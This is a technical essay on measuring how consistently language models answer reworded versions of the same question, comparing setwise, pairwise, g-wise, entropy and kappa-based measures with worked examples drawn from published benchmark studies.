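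Set sizes often differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. For example, the stricter check that Faghih and colleagues applied to GSM8K paraphrases roughly halved their number when GPT-5.4-mini was the second judge, but left 7.30 per question when GPT-5 was. If the original counts as one more wording, a model with r = 0.95 would score about 0.62 on the full sets and 0.76 on the halved ones. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that faulty paraphrases had caused much of the disagreement, although they caused none of it in this example.

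The same problem arises within a single test, because questions that are hard to paraphrase have the smallest sets and so the fewest chances to fail. It could also distort comparisons between benchmarks. GPT-4.1 had conflicting labels on 7.7% of the sets from MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, about half its rate on the easier GSM8K. If fewer paraphrases of the competition problems passed the filter, that would explain some of the difference.

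The simplest remedy is to use the same number of wordings for every question and every model. If the sets differ in size, one can average the setwise score over random subsets of a fixed size, say five wordings, from each set. A set of ten with a 9-1 split then scores 0.5, because half of its five-wording subsets leave out the one differing answer. Sets with fewer than five wordings have to be dropped from every comparison, which biases the test towards questions that are easy to paraphrase.

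Putting the number in the measure's name also helps. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), which repeats identical questions instead of rewording them, reports a "total agreement rate@N", where N is the number of runs, so readers can see that a rate "@10" should not be compared with a rate "@5". One version of the measure requires the answers to match character for character, and the other compares only the chosen options, which a program extracts from the answers.

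### Telling one odd answer from ten different ones

Setwise agreement is 0 for a set of ten wordings whether nine of the answers match or all ten differ, a difference that would matter to a developer. Several other measures also use the whole set but give graded scores. The table shows their scores for these two cases and for an even split between two answers.

| Measure | 9-1 | 5-5 | Ten different answers |
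| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setwise agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode share | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Normalised entropy (0 is most stable) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Number of distinct answers | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| At least four in five agree | yes | no | no |

Mode share is the share of wordings that get the set's most frequent label. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, report it as the "maximum consistency rate", alongside a pairwise rate, for 490 questions with ten paraphrases each. It is easy to interpret as the chance that a randomly picked wording gets the most frequent answer. But it doesn't depend on how the other answers are divided. A 6-4 split and a 6-1-1-1-1 split both score 0.6, although the first contains two different answers and the second contains five.

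Mode share also depends somewhat on set size, since some answer is always the most common. A model that picks between two answers at random with equal probability has an expected mode share of 0.69 with five wordings and 0.62 with ten. Setwise agreement also falls as the set grows, but much more sharply.

Entropy does reflect how the minority answers divide. It is

H = −Σ p_l log p_l,

which is 0 when all the answers match and grows as they spread over more labels. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) averages it over questions with ten paraphrases each and gives the example of a 7-2-1 split, with an entropy of 1.16. That figure uses logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms the same split has an entropy of 0.80, so a raw entropy means little unless the paper states the base. *POSIX* (2024) makes the entropy of the responses one of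 four ingredients in an index of sensitivity to prompts.

Dividing the entropy by its largest possible value removes the dependence on the logarithm's base, but papers disagree on what that value is. Faghih and colleagues divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. The table similarly uses log 10 for ten wordings. The drawback is that this divisor grows with the number of wordings, so a 9-1 split scores 0.14 and an 18-2 split scores 0.11, although the answers divide in the same proportions.

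Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, instead divide by the logarithm of the number of classes the model can choose from. Both splits then get the same score, but the method needs a fixed list of classes, so it does not suit questions whose answer could be any number. They call the result "sensitivity" and use it to compare prompts. On a task with two classes, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3 70B had a sensitivity of 0.16 with a plain instruction and 0.05 with one worked example per class. A detailed description of each class, which a developer might have expected to help, made the model less stable, with a sensitivity of 0.21.

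Errica and colleagues used 30 rephrasings of the instruction, after finding that more made no significant difference. One would expect this of entropy with their divisor, because each label's share of the answers stabilizes as the number of wordings grows. Setwise agreement does not stabilize in the same way as long as new wordings keep producing rare deviations.

Counting distinct answers is simpler still. *Explain-Query-Test* (2025) bases its "answer consistency score" on this count. The score is 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they all differ. The count shows how many different answers a user might get, but it is the same for a 9-1 split as for a 5-5 split. For yes-no questions, the count can only be one or two, so it gives the same information as setwise agreement.

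Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, combine the number of different answers with how often each occurs. They gave translation models many versions of a sentence that should have the same English translation, because the versions differ only in nuances that English does not easily express, such as the choice of a Japanese pronoun. Their score, CONSIST, ranks the groups of identical translations by size, divides each group's share of the versions by its rank, and adds the results. If 1,000 versions produce one translation 750 times, another 200 times and a third 50 times, the score is 0.75 + 0.20/2 + 0.05/3 = 0.87. A 9-1 split between two translations scores 0.95.

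CONSIST gives sets a score above zero even when no two answers agree. Ten different answers score 0.29 and five different answers score 0.46, so the lowest score depends on the size of the set. In practice, the choice of graded score may not matter much. Bremerman and colleagues also calculated a pairwise score based on overlapping words for four versions of a Portuguese-English model. Both scores ranked the four versions in the same order, ranging from 47.3 to 77.6 on CONSIST and from 53 to 78.3 on the pairwise score.

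The remaining option is to keep a threshold but not require every wording to get the same answer. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of five paraphrases led to the same choice. The paper also reports a pairwise figure of 81% and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56.

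With two options and five wordings, only a 3-2 split, the most divided one possible, fails this test. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would pass 37.5% of the time, so 75.9% is less impressive than it looks. The setwise score can also be calculated if every answer was one of the two options and the pairwise figure is an average over all pairs of those same answers. The 3-2 sets make up 24.1% of the total and have a pairwise agreement of 0.4. For the overall average to be 0.81, about 11% of the sets must have split 4-1 and about 65% must have been unanimous, which is the setwise score.

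A lower pass mark nearly removes the dependence on set size. For the model with r = 0.95, the chance that at least 80% of the wordings agree is 0.98 with 5 wordings and 0.99 with 10, whereas the chance that all of them agree falls from 0.77 to 0.60. But the lower mark ignores rare deviations, so it is unsuitable when someone can choose the wording, since a 4-1 set should then count as a failure.

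### Six benchmarks in six wordings

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, avoided the problem of unequal sets by using six wordings of every question. They took 52,935 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-C, OpenBookQA and SciQ cover science, MMLU covers 57 subjects from history to law, HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose how a passage continues, and RACE has reading comprehension questions from school English exams. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, while the four answer options and their order stayed the same. Each of the 34 models' answers was the option it assigned the highest probability, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

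Averaged over the models, about 70 to 85% of questions got the same answer for all six wordings, depending on the benchmark. Agreement was lowest on RACE and OpenBookQA, which Lunardi and colleagues attribute to more complex and ambiguous questions. When the answers differed, there were usually only two. Between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions got three different answers, and fewer than 1% got all four. These counts do not show whether a typical question with differing answers had one odd answer in six or an even split.

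The averages probably overstate the models' consistency. The six least accurate models have the same accuracy, to within a percentage point, on every benchmark (about 22% on ARC-C and 27% on OpenBookQA, for example). This is what would happen if all six chose the same option number every time. A model that does this has perfect setwise agreement, and Lunardi and colleagues report that a few models give every wording the same answer on nearly 100% of questions. If all six are at 100%, the average for the other 28 models is roughly 64 to 82%.

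These six models may also explain a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, but add that this does not explain why the most "stubborn" models are wrong most often. All six models are in the smaller group, and they supply 36 points to its correlation, since each point is one model on one benchmark. If those points combine perfect consistency with chance-level accuracy, they would pull the correlation down sharply. Comparing how often each model chose each option number would show whether this is the explanation.

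Lunardi and colleagues also recalculated the results with fewer wordings. Adding a paraphrase cannot raise the share of questions with a single answer, whatever the paraphrase is like. The share fell with every paraphrase they added, which they take as a sign that the paraphrases increasingly confuse the models and are of good quality. A more informative check was to add the wordings in reverse order, with the original last. This gave nearly the same curves, so the disagreement does not seem to come mainly from the original or from any one position in the list of paraphrases.

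In a side experiment, they had the models reason step by step five times and took a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%. But Faghih and colleagues found that the Qwen-3 models became both more accurate and more consistent when they reasoned at length. The results are hard to compare, because Faghih and colleagues measured consistency by the mismatch rate, and many of the models in the other experiment could not reliably reason step by step.

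To see whether rewording changes the rankings, Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each benchmark, choosing one of the six wordings at random for each question. Most models did worse on these versions than on the original benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order, ignoring ties.

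A high tau is easier to reach when models differ a lot in accuracy, and these models averaged from 24% to 87%. It is weaker evidence about models with similar accuracy, such as the top three, which are within two points of each other. The tau also covers only rankings by accuracy. The six models that seem to choose the same option every time rank last on accuracy but would rank at or near the top on setwise agreement.

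## How the two measures are related, and when they rank models differently

If two wordings get the same label, and one of them gets the same label as a third, then all three labels are the same. In mathematical terms, equality of labels is transitive. A set is therefore unanimous exactly when all its pairs agree, so a set that scores 1 on one measure also scores 1 on the other. (This can fail when "the same" only means "similar enough", as it often does for free text.)

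Sharing a label is transitive, so ten wordings are unanimous if the original's label matches the other nine. Original-anchored agreement, like pairwise agreement, is therefore 1 only for unanimous sets. Transitivity also rules out very small amounts of disagreement. If two wordings get different labels, each further wording can match at most one of them, so it adds at least one conflicting pair. A set of n wordings that is not unanimous has at least n − 1 conflicting pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, and its pairwise agreement is at most 1 − 2/n, which is 0.6 for a set of five.

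The measures therefore differ only in how they score the sets that are not unanimous, the divided sets. Setwise agreement gives each of them 0. Pairwise agreement gives them anything from 0 to 1 − 2/n. Let P be the pairwise agreement of a whole test, averaged over its sets, and let B be the average pairwise agreement of the divided sets alone. Each unanimous set contributes a 1, so

P = S + (1 − S)B.

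P is never lower than S, and the gap depends on how close the divided sets come to unanimity. Three tests with five wordings per question show how wide it can be:

| Sets in the test | P | S | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All split 4-1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| One third unanimous, two thirds split 3-2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 60% unanimous, 40% with five different answers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Although P is the same in all three tests, a user who keeps rephrasing can change the answer to every question in the top row but to only 40% of those in the bottom row.

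Readers can calculate B from any paper that reports both P and S, since B = (P − S)/(1 − S). Faghih and colleagues report both kinds of rate for 13 models, but their pairwise rate includes comparisons of a wording with itself, which makes B slightly too high.

### A reversal

Suppose each question has five wordings. On every question, model X gives the same answer to four wordings and a different answer to the fifth. Model Y gives five identical answers on half the questions and five different answers on the other half. X has a pairwise agreement of 0.6 and a setwise agreement of 0, while Y scores 0.5 on both, so X ranks higher on pairwise agreement and Y ranks higher on setwise agreement.

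Which model is better depends on the use. If many people each ask once, any two of them are more likely to get the same answer from X. A system that acts only on unanimous answers would have to pass every case to a person if it used X, but only half of them if it used Y. A system that takes the most common of the five answers would always have an answer with X, but would have none on half the questions with Y.

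The equation for P shows when such a reversal is possible. Solving it for S gives

S = (P − B)/(1 − B),

which rises with P and falls as B rises. So a model can lead on pairwise agreement and trail on setwise agreement only if its divided sets are closer to unanimity than the other model's. In the example, B is 0.6 for X and 0 for Y.

If only one kind of division is possible, B is the same for every model and the rankings cannot differ. With two wordings, a divided set always scores 0, so S = P. *BECEL* has one paraphrase per original, so its single consistency figure is both pairwise and setwise. With three wordings and two labels, every divided set splits 2-1, so B is 1/3 and S = (3P − 1)/2. Warrens (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Multirater Kappas Based on 2-Agreement and 3-Agreement*, derives the same relation for three human raters who answer yes or no. With a third label or a fourth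 wording, the two measures can rank a pair of models in opposite orders.

### How far one figure limits the other

The range of B also gives the range of S for a known P. B is highest, at 1 − 2/n, when every divided set has a single odd answer. It is lowest when the answers in every divided set spread as evenly as possible over the available labels. Let m be the pairwise agreement of such an evenly spread set. Putting the two extremes into the formula for S gives

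1 − n(1 − P)/2 ≤ S ≤ (P − m)/(1 − m),

with 0 as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative. If there are at least as many possible labels as wordings, m is 0 and the upper limit is P itself. With two labels, m is 0.4 for five wordings and 0.44 for ten. The table shows the limits on S when P is 0.90.

| Wordings per set | Lowest S | Highest S, two labels | Highest S, n or more labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
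| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

With 20 wordings, a model can have a pairwise agreement of 0.90 and still give at least one odd answer on every question. With ten wordings, the same is possible at lower levels of pairwise agreement. Mistral Large's pairwise agreement on MATH was 69.7% across the ten prompts of *SCORE*, which is compatible with a setwise agreement anywhere from 0 to 0.70. At least eight of its ten answers were equivalent on only 60% of the problems, which lowers the upper limit to 0.60.

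Conversely, for a known S, P lies between S + (1 − S)m and 1 − 2(1 − S)/n. Lunardi and colleagues found that, on their least stable benchmark, roughly 70% of questions got the same answer across all six wordings, and few of the others got more than two different answers. Average pairwise agreement on that benchmark must therefore have been between about 0.81 and 0.90.

A lead on pairwise agreement guarantees a lead on setwise agreement only if the leading model's range of possible setwise scores lies entirely above the other's. With ten wordings and many possible labels, this requires the leading model to have less than 20% as many conflicting pairs as the other. With two labels, less than 36% as many is enough. With five wordings, the thresholds are 40% for many labels and 67% for two. Models that are close on pairwise agreement can therefore rank in either order on setwise agreement, although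 the arithmetic does not imply that a reversal is likely.

### Between pairs and whole sets

Instead of looking at pairs or at the whole set, one can look at groups of three or four wordings. The g-wise agreement of a set is the share of its subsets of g wordings in which every wording gets the same label. Write C(n, g) for the number of ways to choose g items from n. A label that c_l wordings share supplies C(c_l, g) matching subsets, or none if c_l is smaller than g, so

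A_g = Σ C(c_l, g) / C(n, g).

With g = 2, this is the all-pairs formula. With g = n, the only subset is the whole set, so the formula gives 1 if all the answers agree and 0 otherwise. The Suez set has ten subsets of three wordings, and four of them leave out the one answer that differs, so A_3 = 0.4.

| Split | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
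| 4-1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3-2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model X has the scores in the 4-1 row. Model Y scores 0.5 at every g, because its sets are either unanimous or have no matches. So X scores higher at g = 2, and Y scores higher from g = 3 onwards.

When each set contains at most two different labels, the relation for three wordings holds for every triple in a larger set, so A_3 = (3A_2 − 1)/2 however the labels are split. The 4-1 and 3-2 rows both satisfy this equation. On yes-no questions, g = 2 and g = 3 therefore rank models the same way, and rankings can differ only when g is 4 or more.

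Averaging the setwise score over random subsets of five wordings, which the previous section suggested for sets of unequal size, amounts to estimating 5-wise agreement. Its advantage becomes clear if we treat the wordings as independent random draws from all the ways people might ask the question. Let r_l be the chance that a wording drawn in this way gets label l. The chance that g of them all get label l is r_l multiplied by itself g times, so the chance that they all match is

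Σ r_l^g.

Every subset of g wordings has this same chance of matching, so the expected value of the average over subsets equals that chance, however many wordings the set contains. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (Gates, 2026) gives the formula for repeated draws of any kind and shows that it is unbiased. Adding wordings makes the estimate more precise but does not change what it estimates. For setwise agreement, adding wordings can change the expected value, because g is the size of the set.

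### Why a larger g penalises rare deviations

Compare a question on which 99% of wordings get the usual answer with one on which the model in effect flips a coin. The chance that the answers in a random group do not all match is as follows:

| Group size | 99% usual answer | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Going from pairs to groups of 20 multiplies the penalty for the rare deviation by about nine. The penalty for the coin flip can only double, because it is already 0.50. For groups of size g, the penalty for a rare deviation with probability e is roughly g times e, as long as that product is small. When g is large, a model's score depends mainly on how many questions show any deviation, and hardly at all on how inconsistent the model is on its worst questions.

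Gates describes a larger g as shifting sensitivity towards high-probability outcomes, which is consistent with the score being more sensitive to rare deviations. When g is large, r_l^g is tiny for every label except the most common one, so the score depends almost entirely on that label's share. Rare deviations lower the score by reducing this share, and it makes little difference whether the deviating answers agree with each other.

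This can reverse the order of two sets as well as two models. For example, suppose the answers to one set of ten wordings split 5-5 and the answers to another split 6-1-1-1-1. The 5-5 set has higher pairwise agreement, 0.44 against 0.33, because its other five answers also match each other. At g = 3 the sets tie at 0.17. At g = 4 the 6-1-1-1-1 set scores higher, 0.07 against 0.05, because its largest group of matching answers is bigger. Setwise agreement is 0 for both.

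In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) found the same kind of reversal in word frequencies. Srivastava repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output, which was generated at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word. After nine rounds at a temperature of 0.95, two words picked at random from the model's text were more likely to match than before training. But the most common word had become less frequent, so a large group of randomly picked words was less likely to all match. This shows that such reversals also occur outside constructed examples, although the experiment did not involve paraphrases.

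### Using both figures to find the cause

For a given P, the setwise score is lowest when exactly one answer in every divided set differs from the rest. Independent random wordings would not produce this pattern. Suppose a test has two labels and ten wordings per question, and P is 0.80. If every question is equally unstable, each wording has an 89% chance of getting the usual answer, and the expected setwise agreement is about 0.30.

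If some questions are less stable than others, setwise agreement will be higher. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, proves the corresponding result for repeated attempts at a task. When the chance of success varies, the chance that k attempts all succeed is at least the average chance of success to the power k, because very reliable cases raise that chance by more than unreliable ones lower it. For rewording, the extreme case with P = 0.80 is a model whose answers are unanimous on 64% of the questions and split 5-5 on the rest, which gives a setwise agreement of 0.64.

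A setwise score well below 0.30 would need a different explanation, since differences in stability between questions can only raise it. One possible cause is a faulty template that always gets a different answer from the other nine. Every set would then have a 9-1 split, so P would still be 0.80 but S would be 0. A developer with both figures can compare S with the value expected for equally unstable questions, then look for problem questions if S is much higher or problem wording if it is much lower. This is only a rough guide, because a test can have both problems and their effects on S can cancel out.

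### How close g can be to the size of the set

Researchers who test agents use pass^k, a measure closely related to g-wise agreement. It is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the usual estimate as an average over all subsets of k attempts. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), which is the g-wise formula counting only agreement on "success".

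*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) points out that the estimate is 0 whenever a task has fewer than k successes, even if it has nearly k. For 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, the paper therefore reports (c/n)^k, which it acknowledges is biased. The equivalent for rewording is Σ p_l^g. With g = 2, this is the sum of squared shares that counts each wording as matching itself. The bias grows with g. If a model has a 95% chance of giving its usual answer and otherwise gives a single alternative, then with five wordings and g = 5 the true chance that all five answers match is 0.77, but Σ p_l^g averages 0.84.

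The zeros don't distort the average over a whole test, because they offset the sets that score 1 only because their few wordings happened to miss a deviation. They are a problem only when comparing individual sets, and using a g well below the number of wordings then helps. With either estimate, one has to score each set before averaging, since raising the overall average to a power gives a different result, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes for agents.

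### The same choice among human raters

Statisticians had to choose between pairwise and setwise measures long before language models existed, when they measured whether several raters put the same cases into the same categories. Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández (2019), in *Multi-rater delta*, trace two definitions of agreement to a 1977 article by Hubert. The first requires every rater to choose the same category for a case, while the second counts any two raters who choose the same category as an agreement. Conger (1980), in *Integration and generalization of kappas for multiple raters*, argued that these definitions are two ends of a continuum and that choosing any point on it is arbitrary. The term "g-wise agreement" comes from Conger's article.

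The statistical literature offers only loose advice on choosing g. Warrens's paper on the equivalence of kappas cites the view that requiring all raters to agree is useful when a researcher's demands are extremely high, since a single deviating rating then counts as no agreement. It also cites Conger's suggestion of using triples when demands are only slightly higher than usual. For yes-no ratings, however, triples give the same information as pairs.

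The name "Hubert's kappa" can be confusing because Warrens (2010), in *Inequalities between multi-rater kappas*, uses it for a pairwise coefficient, while Martín Andrés and Álvarez Hernández use it for both a pairwise and an all-rater one. The four coefficients Warrens compares are all pairwise and differ in how they estimate chance agreement, so the inequalities between them do not show how pairwise agreement relates to setwise agreement.

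One of the inequalities is still relevant to rewording. Warrens proves that Fleiss's kappa is never higher than Hubert's pairwise kappa. Fleiss's kappa estimates chance agreement from the label frequencies of all raters together, whereas Hubert's uses each rater's own frequencies. In an example with eight pathologists and 30 images of breast tissue, the two were almost identical, at 0.8324 for Fleiss's and 0.8328 for Hubert's.

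Separate frequencies make sense when the same templates apply to every question, as in *SCORE*, because each template is then like a rater with its own tendencies. When a model writes new paraphrases for each question, pooling the frequencies is better, because the third paraphrase of one question has no particular connection with the third paraphrase of another.

### Chance correction for groups larger than two

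The kappa formula extends easily to larger groups. If Ā_g is the average g-wise agreement over the test, and q_l is again the share of label l among all the answers, then

κ_g = (Ā_g − E_g) / (1 − E_g), with E_g = Σ q_l^g.

E_g is approximately the chance that g answers would match if someone shuffled all the answers among the questions. With five wordings and two equally common labels, the chance that all five answers match is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.06, while the chance that a pair matches is 0.50. If 90% of the answers have one label, these chances rise to 0.59 for all five and 0.82 for a pair. Chance therefore produces little setwise agreement when the labels are balanced but a lot when they are skewed. A setwise agreement of 0.80 gives a κ_5 of 0.79 with the balanced labels and 0.51 with the skewed ones.

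κ_g still depends on set size after the correction. With two balanced labels, a model that gives its usual answer to 95% of wordings has a κ_g of 0.81 for pairs, 0.76 for sets of five and 0.60 for sets of ten.

Warrens (2012), in *A family of multi-rater kappas that can always be increased and decreased*, works through an example in which three pathologists sorted 118 slides of cervical tissue into five categories, from negative to invasive cancer. Pairs of pathologists agreed on 57% of the slides on average, and all three agreed on 40%, a gap of 17 points. After correction for chance using each rater's own frequencies, the figures are 0.41 and 0.35, so most of the gap disappears.

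The example also shows that merging categories can move the two kappas in opposite directions. With the two mildest categories merged, kappa was 0.47 for pairs and 0.43 for all three pathologists. Adding the next category, carcinoma in situ, to the merged group lowered the pairwise kappa to 0.44 and raised the three-way kappa to 0.44. Raw agreement rose for both measures, as it must when categories merge, but for pairs chance agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.76, which outweighed the gain in raw agreement. Counting all of a language model's wrong answers as one label also merges categories, so it can change which model has the higher kappa, and the result may depend on whether the kappa is pairwise or setwise.

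Warrens proves that with two labels the kappas for pairs and triples are identical, but a kappa for four raters can rank data sets differently. Warrens gives two invented data sets, each with four raters and 15 cases, in which the raters are unanimous on ten cases. The first has the higher pairwise kappa (0.645 against 0.564) but the lower four-way kappa (0.599 against 0.625). The published figures fit only if the five disputed cases split 3-1 in favour of "yes" in the first data set and 2-2 in the second, although the printed table shows a single "yes" where the figures require three.

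Uncorrected setwise agreement is 0.67 in both data sets, so the four-way kappas differ only because of the correction for chance. "Yes" is more common in the data set with the 3-1 splits, which makes unanimity by chance more likely there, at 0.17 against 0.11. The 3-1 splits also raise pairwise agreement from 0.78 to 0.83, which more than offsets the higher chance agreement between pairs. They don't count as agreement in the four-way kappa, so nothing there offsets the larger correction for chance.

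## Agreement on the correct answer

Many tests record only whether each answer was right. Pairwise and setwise agreement can be computed from these records too, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the only labels.

When answers are compared only by whether they are correct, two different wrong answers count as a match, which can raise the scores substantially. Suppose a model gives five different years for the opening of the Suez Canal. If none of them is 1869, both measures rise from 0 to 1. If one of them is 1869, the four wrong answers match one another, so pairwise agreement rises from 0 to 0.6 and setwise agreement stays at 0.

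Agreement on correctness is never lower than agreement on the answers themselves. For yes-no questions the two are equal, since there is only one way to be wrong. For questions with many possible wrong answers they can differ widely, and agreement on correctness is then a poor guide to how often two users would get the same answer.

### All correct, all wrong or mixed

A unanimous set can now be unanimous in two ways. The all-correct rate is the share of equivalence sets in which the model gets every wording right. (Phi-4's 38.2% on reworded GSM8K problems, in the first section, is an all-correct rate.) The any-correct rate is the share in which it gets at least one wording right. A set that counts towards the any-correct rate but not the all-correct rate must contain both right and wrong answers, so

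any-correct rate − all-correct rate = share of mixed sets = 1 − S,

where S is setwise agreement on correctness. For example, if a model gets every wording right in 60 sets out of 100, every wording wrong in 15 and some of each in 25, its all-correct rate is 60%, its any-correct rate is 85% and its setwise agreement is 75%.

Setwise agreement would still be 75% if the 60 and the 15 were swapped, although the model would be far worse. Reporting accuracy as well narrows the range of possible all-correct rates but doesn't determine the exact rate. For example, two models tested on five wordings per question could both have an accuracy of 80% and a setwise agreement of 50%. The first gets every wording right on half the questions and three out of five right on the rest. The second gets every wording right on 40% of the questions, four out of five right on 50%, and none right on 10%. Their all-correct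 rates are 50% and 40%.

The chance that a model answers both wordings in a pair correctly can be calculated from its accuracy, a, and its pairwise agreement on correctness, P. When a pair disagrees on correctness, exactly one answer is right, so the chance that both are right is a − (1 − P)/2. In the example, this is 0.65 for the first model and 0.70 for the second, so the model with the lower all-correct rate does better on pairs. A paper that reports accuracy and pairwise agreement still has to report the all-correct rate separately.

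Accuracy lies between the all-correct and any-correct rates, but it limits them only loosely. With n wordings and accuracy a, the all-correct rate can be as low as 1 − n(1 − a), or 0 if that is negative. At 80% accuracy with five wordings, the all-correct rate can be anywhere from 0 to 80%, and the any-correct rate anywhere from 80% to 100%. Adding wordings never raises the all-correct rate or lowers the any-correct rate, so the gap between them never narrows.

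Lucky guesses also raise the any-correct rate. If a model guesses at random among four options, separately for each of five wordings, it will get at least one wording right on 76% of questions and all five right on only 0.1%. So a high any-correct rate on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that the model knows the answers. It is much better evidence on questions with open answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

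### PC: the chance of getting the same credit

Srikanth and colleagues proposed a pairwise measure of agreement on correctness in 2024. PC, short for paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. The idea is that whoever wrote the test could have phrased each problem differently, and PC estimates how likely the model would have been to get the same credit. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

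PC = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²],

where E means the average over problems.

A model that is 80% accurate can have a PC between 0.68 and 1. PC is lowest, at 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, when the model gets 80% of the phrasings of every problem right. It reaches 1 when the model gets every phrasing right for 80% of the problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest.

Like Σ p_l², the formula counts each wording as matching itself. Srikanth and colleagues collected seven or eight paraphrases per problem on average, so for their data the formula understates disagreement by about an eighth.

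The *ParaNLU* dataset starts from 1,000 existing problems of two kinds. In the first, the model decides whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, if the conclusion is that a woman throwing a bowling ball is getting a strike, learning that the ball has fallen into the gutter weakens it. In the second, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. Three crowd workers each wrote three paraphrases per problem, and one of the dataset's creators checked them all and kept 7,782. Both tasks have two possible answers, so agreement on correctness is the same as agreement on the answers.

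Srikanth and colleagues tested five types of model, from simple word-counting classifiers to GPT-3. None combined high accuracy with high PC. RoBERTa, the most accurate, had a PC of about 0.9, so rewording a problem would have changed whether its answer was correct roughly one time in ten.

They also had two models paraphrase the same problems. On three of the four sets of problems, RoBERTa was more consistent on these paraphrases than on the human-written ones. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar, partly because the crowd workers saw the whole problem while the models saw only the sentence to rewrite. Tests that use machine-written paraphrases, as most recent ones do, may therefore overstate consistency.

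### How much of the variation comes from wording

A PC of 0.9 is less impressive for a model with 90% accuracy than for one with 50%, because a model with accuracy a cannot have a PC below 1 − 2a(1 − a). This minimum is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.82 at 90% and 0.96 at 98%. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from paraphrasing.

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all the scores together is a(1 − a), and the variance among the paraphrases of one problem is θ(1 − θ). By the law of total variance,

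a(1 − a) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is variation between phrasings of the same problem, and the second is variation between problems, some of which are harder than others. Two phrasings of one problem get different credit with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so 1 − PC is twice the first term. Dividing by the total gives the share of the variance that is due to paraphrasing:

share = (1 − PC) / (2a(1 − a)).

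The numerator of this fraction is how often two phrasings of the same problem get different credit. The denominator is how often two answers would get different credit if someone shuffled the answers among the problems. The share due to paraphrasing is observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, which equals 1 − κ, where κ is Fleiss's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement on correctness. This equality is exact if PC is computed from pairs of different wordings. A kappa of 0.65 means that 35% of the variation in correctness comes from wording and 65% from differences between problems.

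The table shows three models with an accuracy of 80%. The last two columns assume five randomly chosen wordings per problem.

| Wordings the model gets right | PC | Share due to wording | All-correct rate | Any-correct rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every problem | 0.68 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All on half the problems, 60% on the other half | 0.76 | 75% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| All on 80% of problems, none on the rest | 1 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

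The share can change how a result should be interpreted. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa was inconsistent only because it relied on clues in the original phrasing, such as words crowd workers tend to use when writing a sentence that weakens a conclusion. They trained a second model on the new sentence alone. If this model still got the original problem right, a clue was probably present. They then calculated the full model's accuracy and PC on problems with and without likely clues. The last column applies the formula above to their figures.

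| Subject of the problems | Clue in the original | Accuracy | PC | Share due to wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday scenes | likely | 85.8% | 0.914 | 35% |
| Everyday scenes | unlikely | 79.6% | 0.840 | 49% |
| Everyday events | likely | 78.0% | 0.874 | 37% |
| Everyday events | unlikely | 79.2% | 0.865 | 41% |
| Social norms | likely | 85.8% | 0.909 | 37% |
| Social norms | unlikely | 90.7% | 0.935 | 39% |

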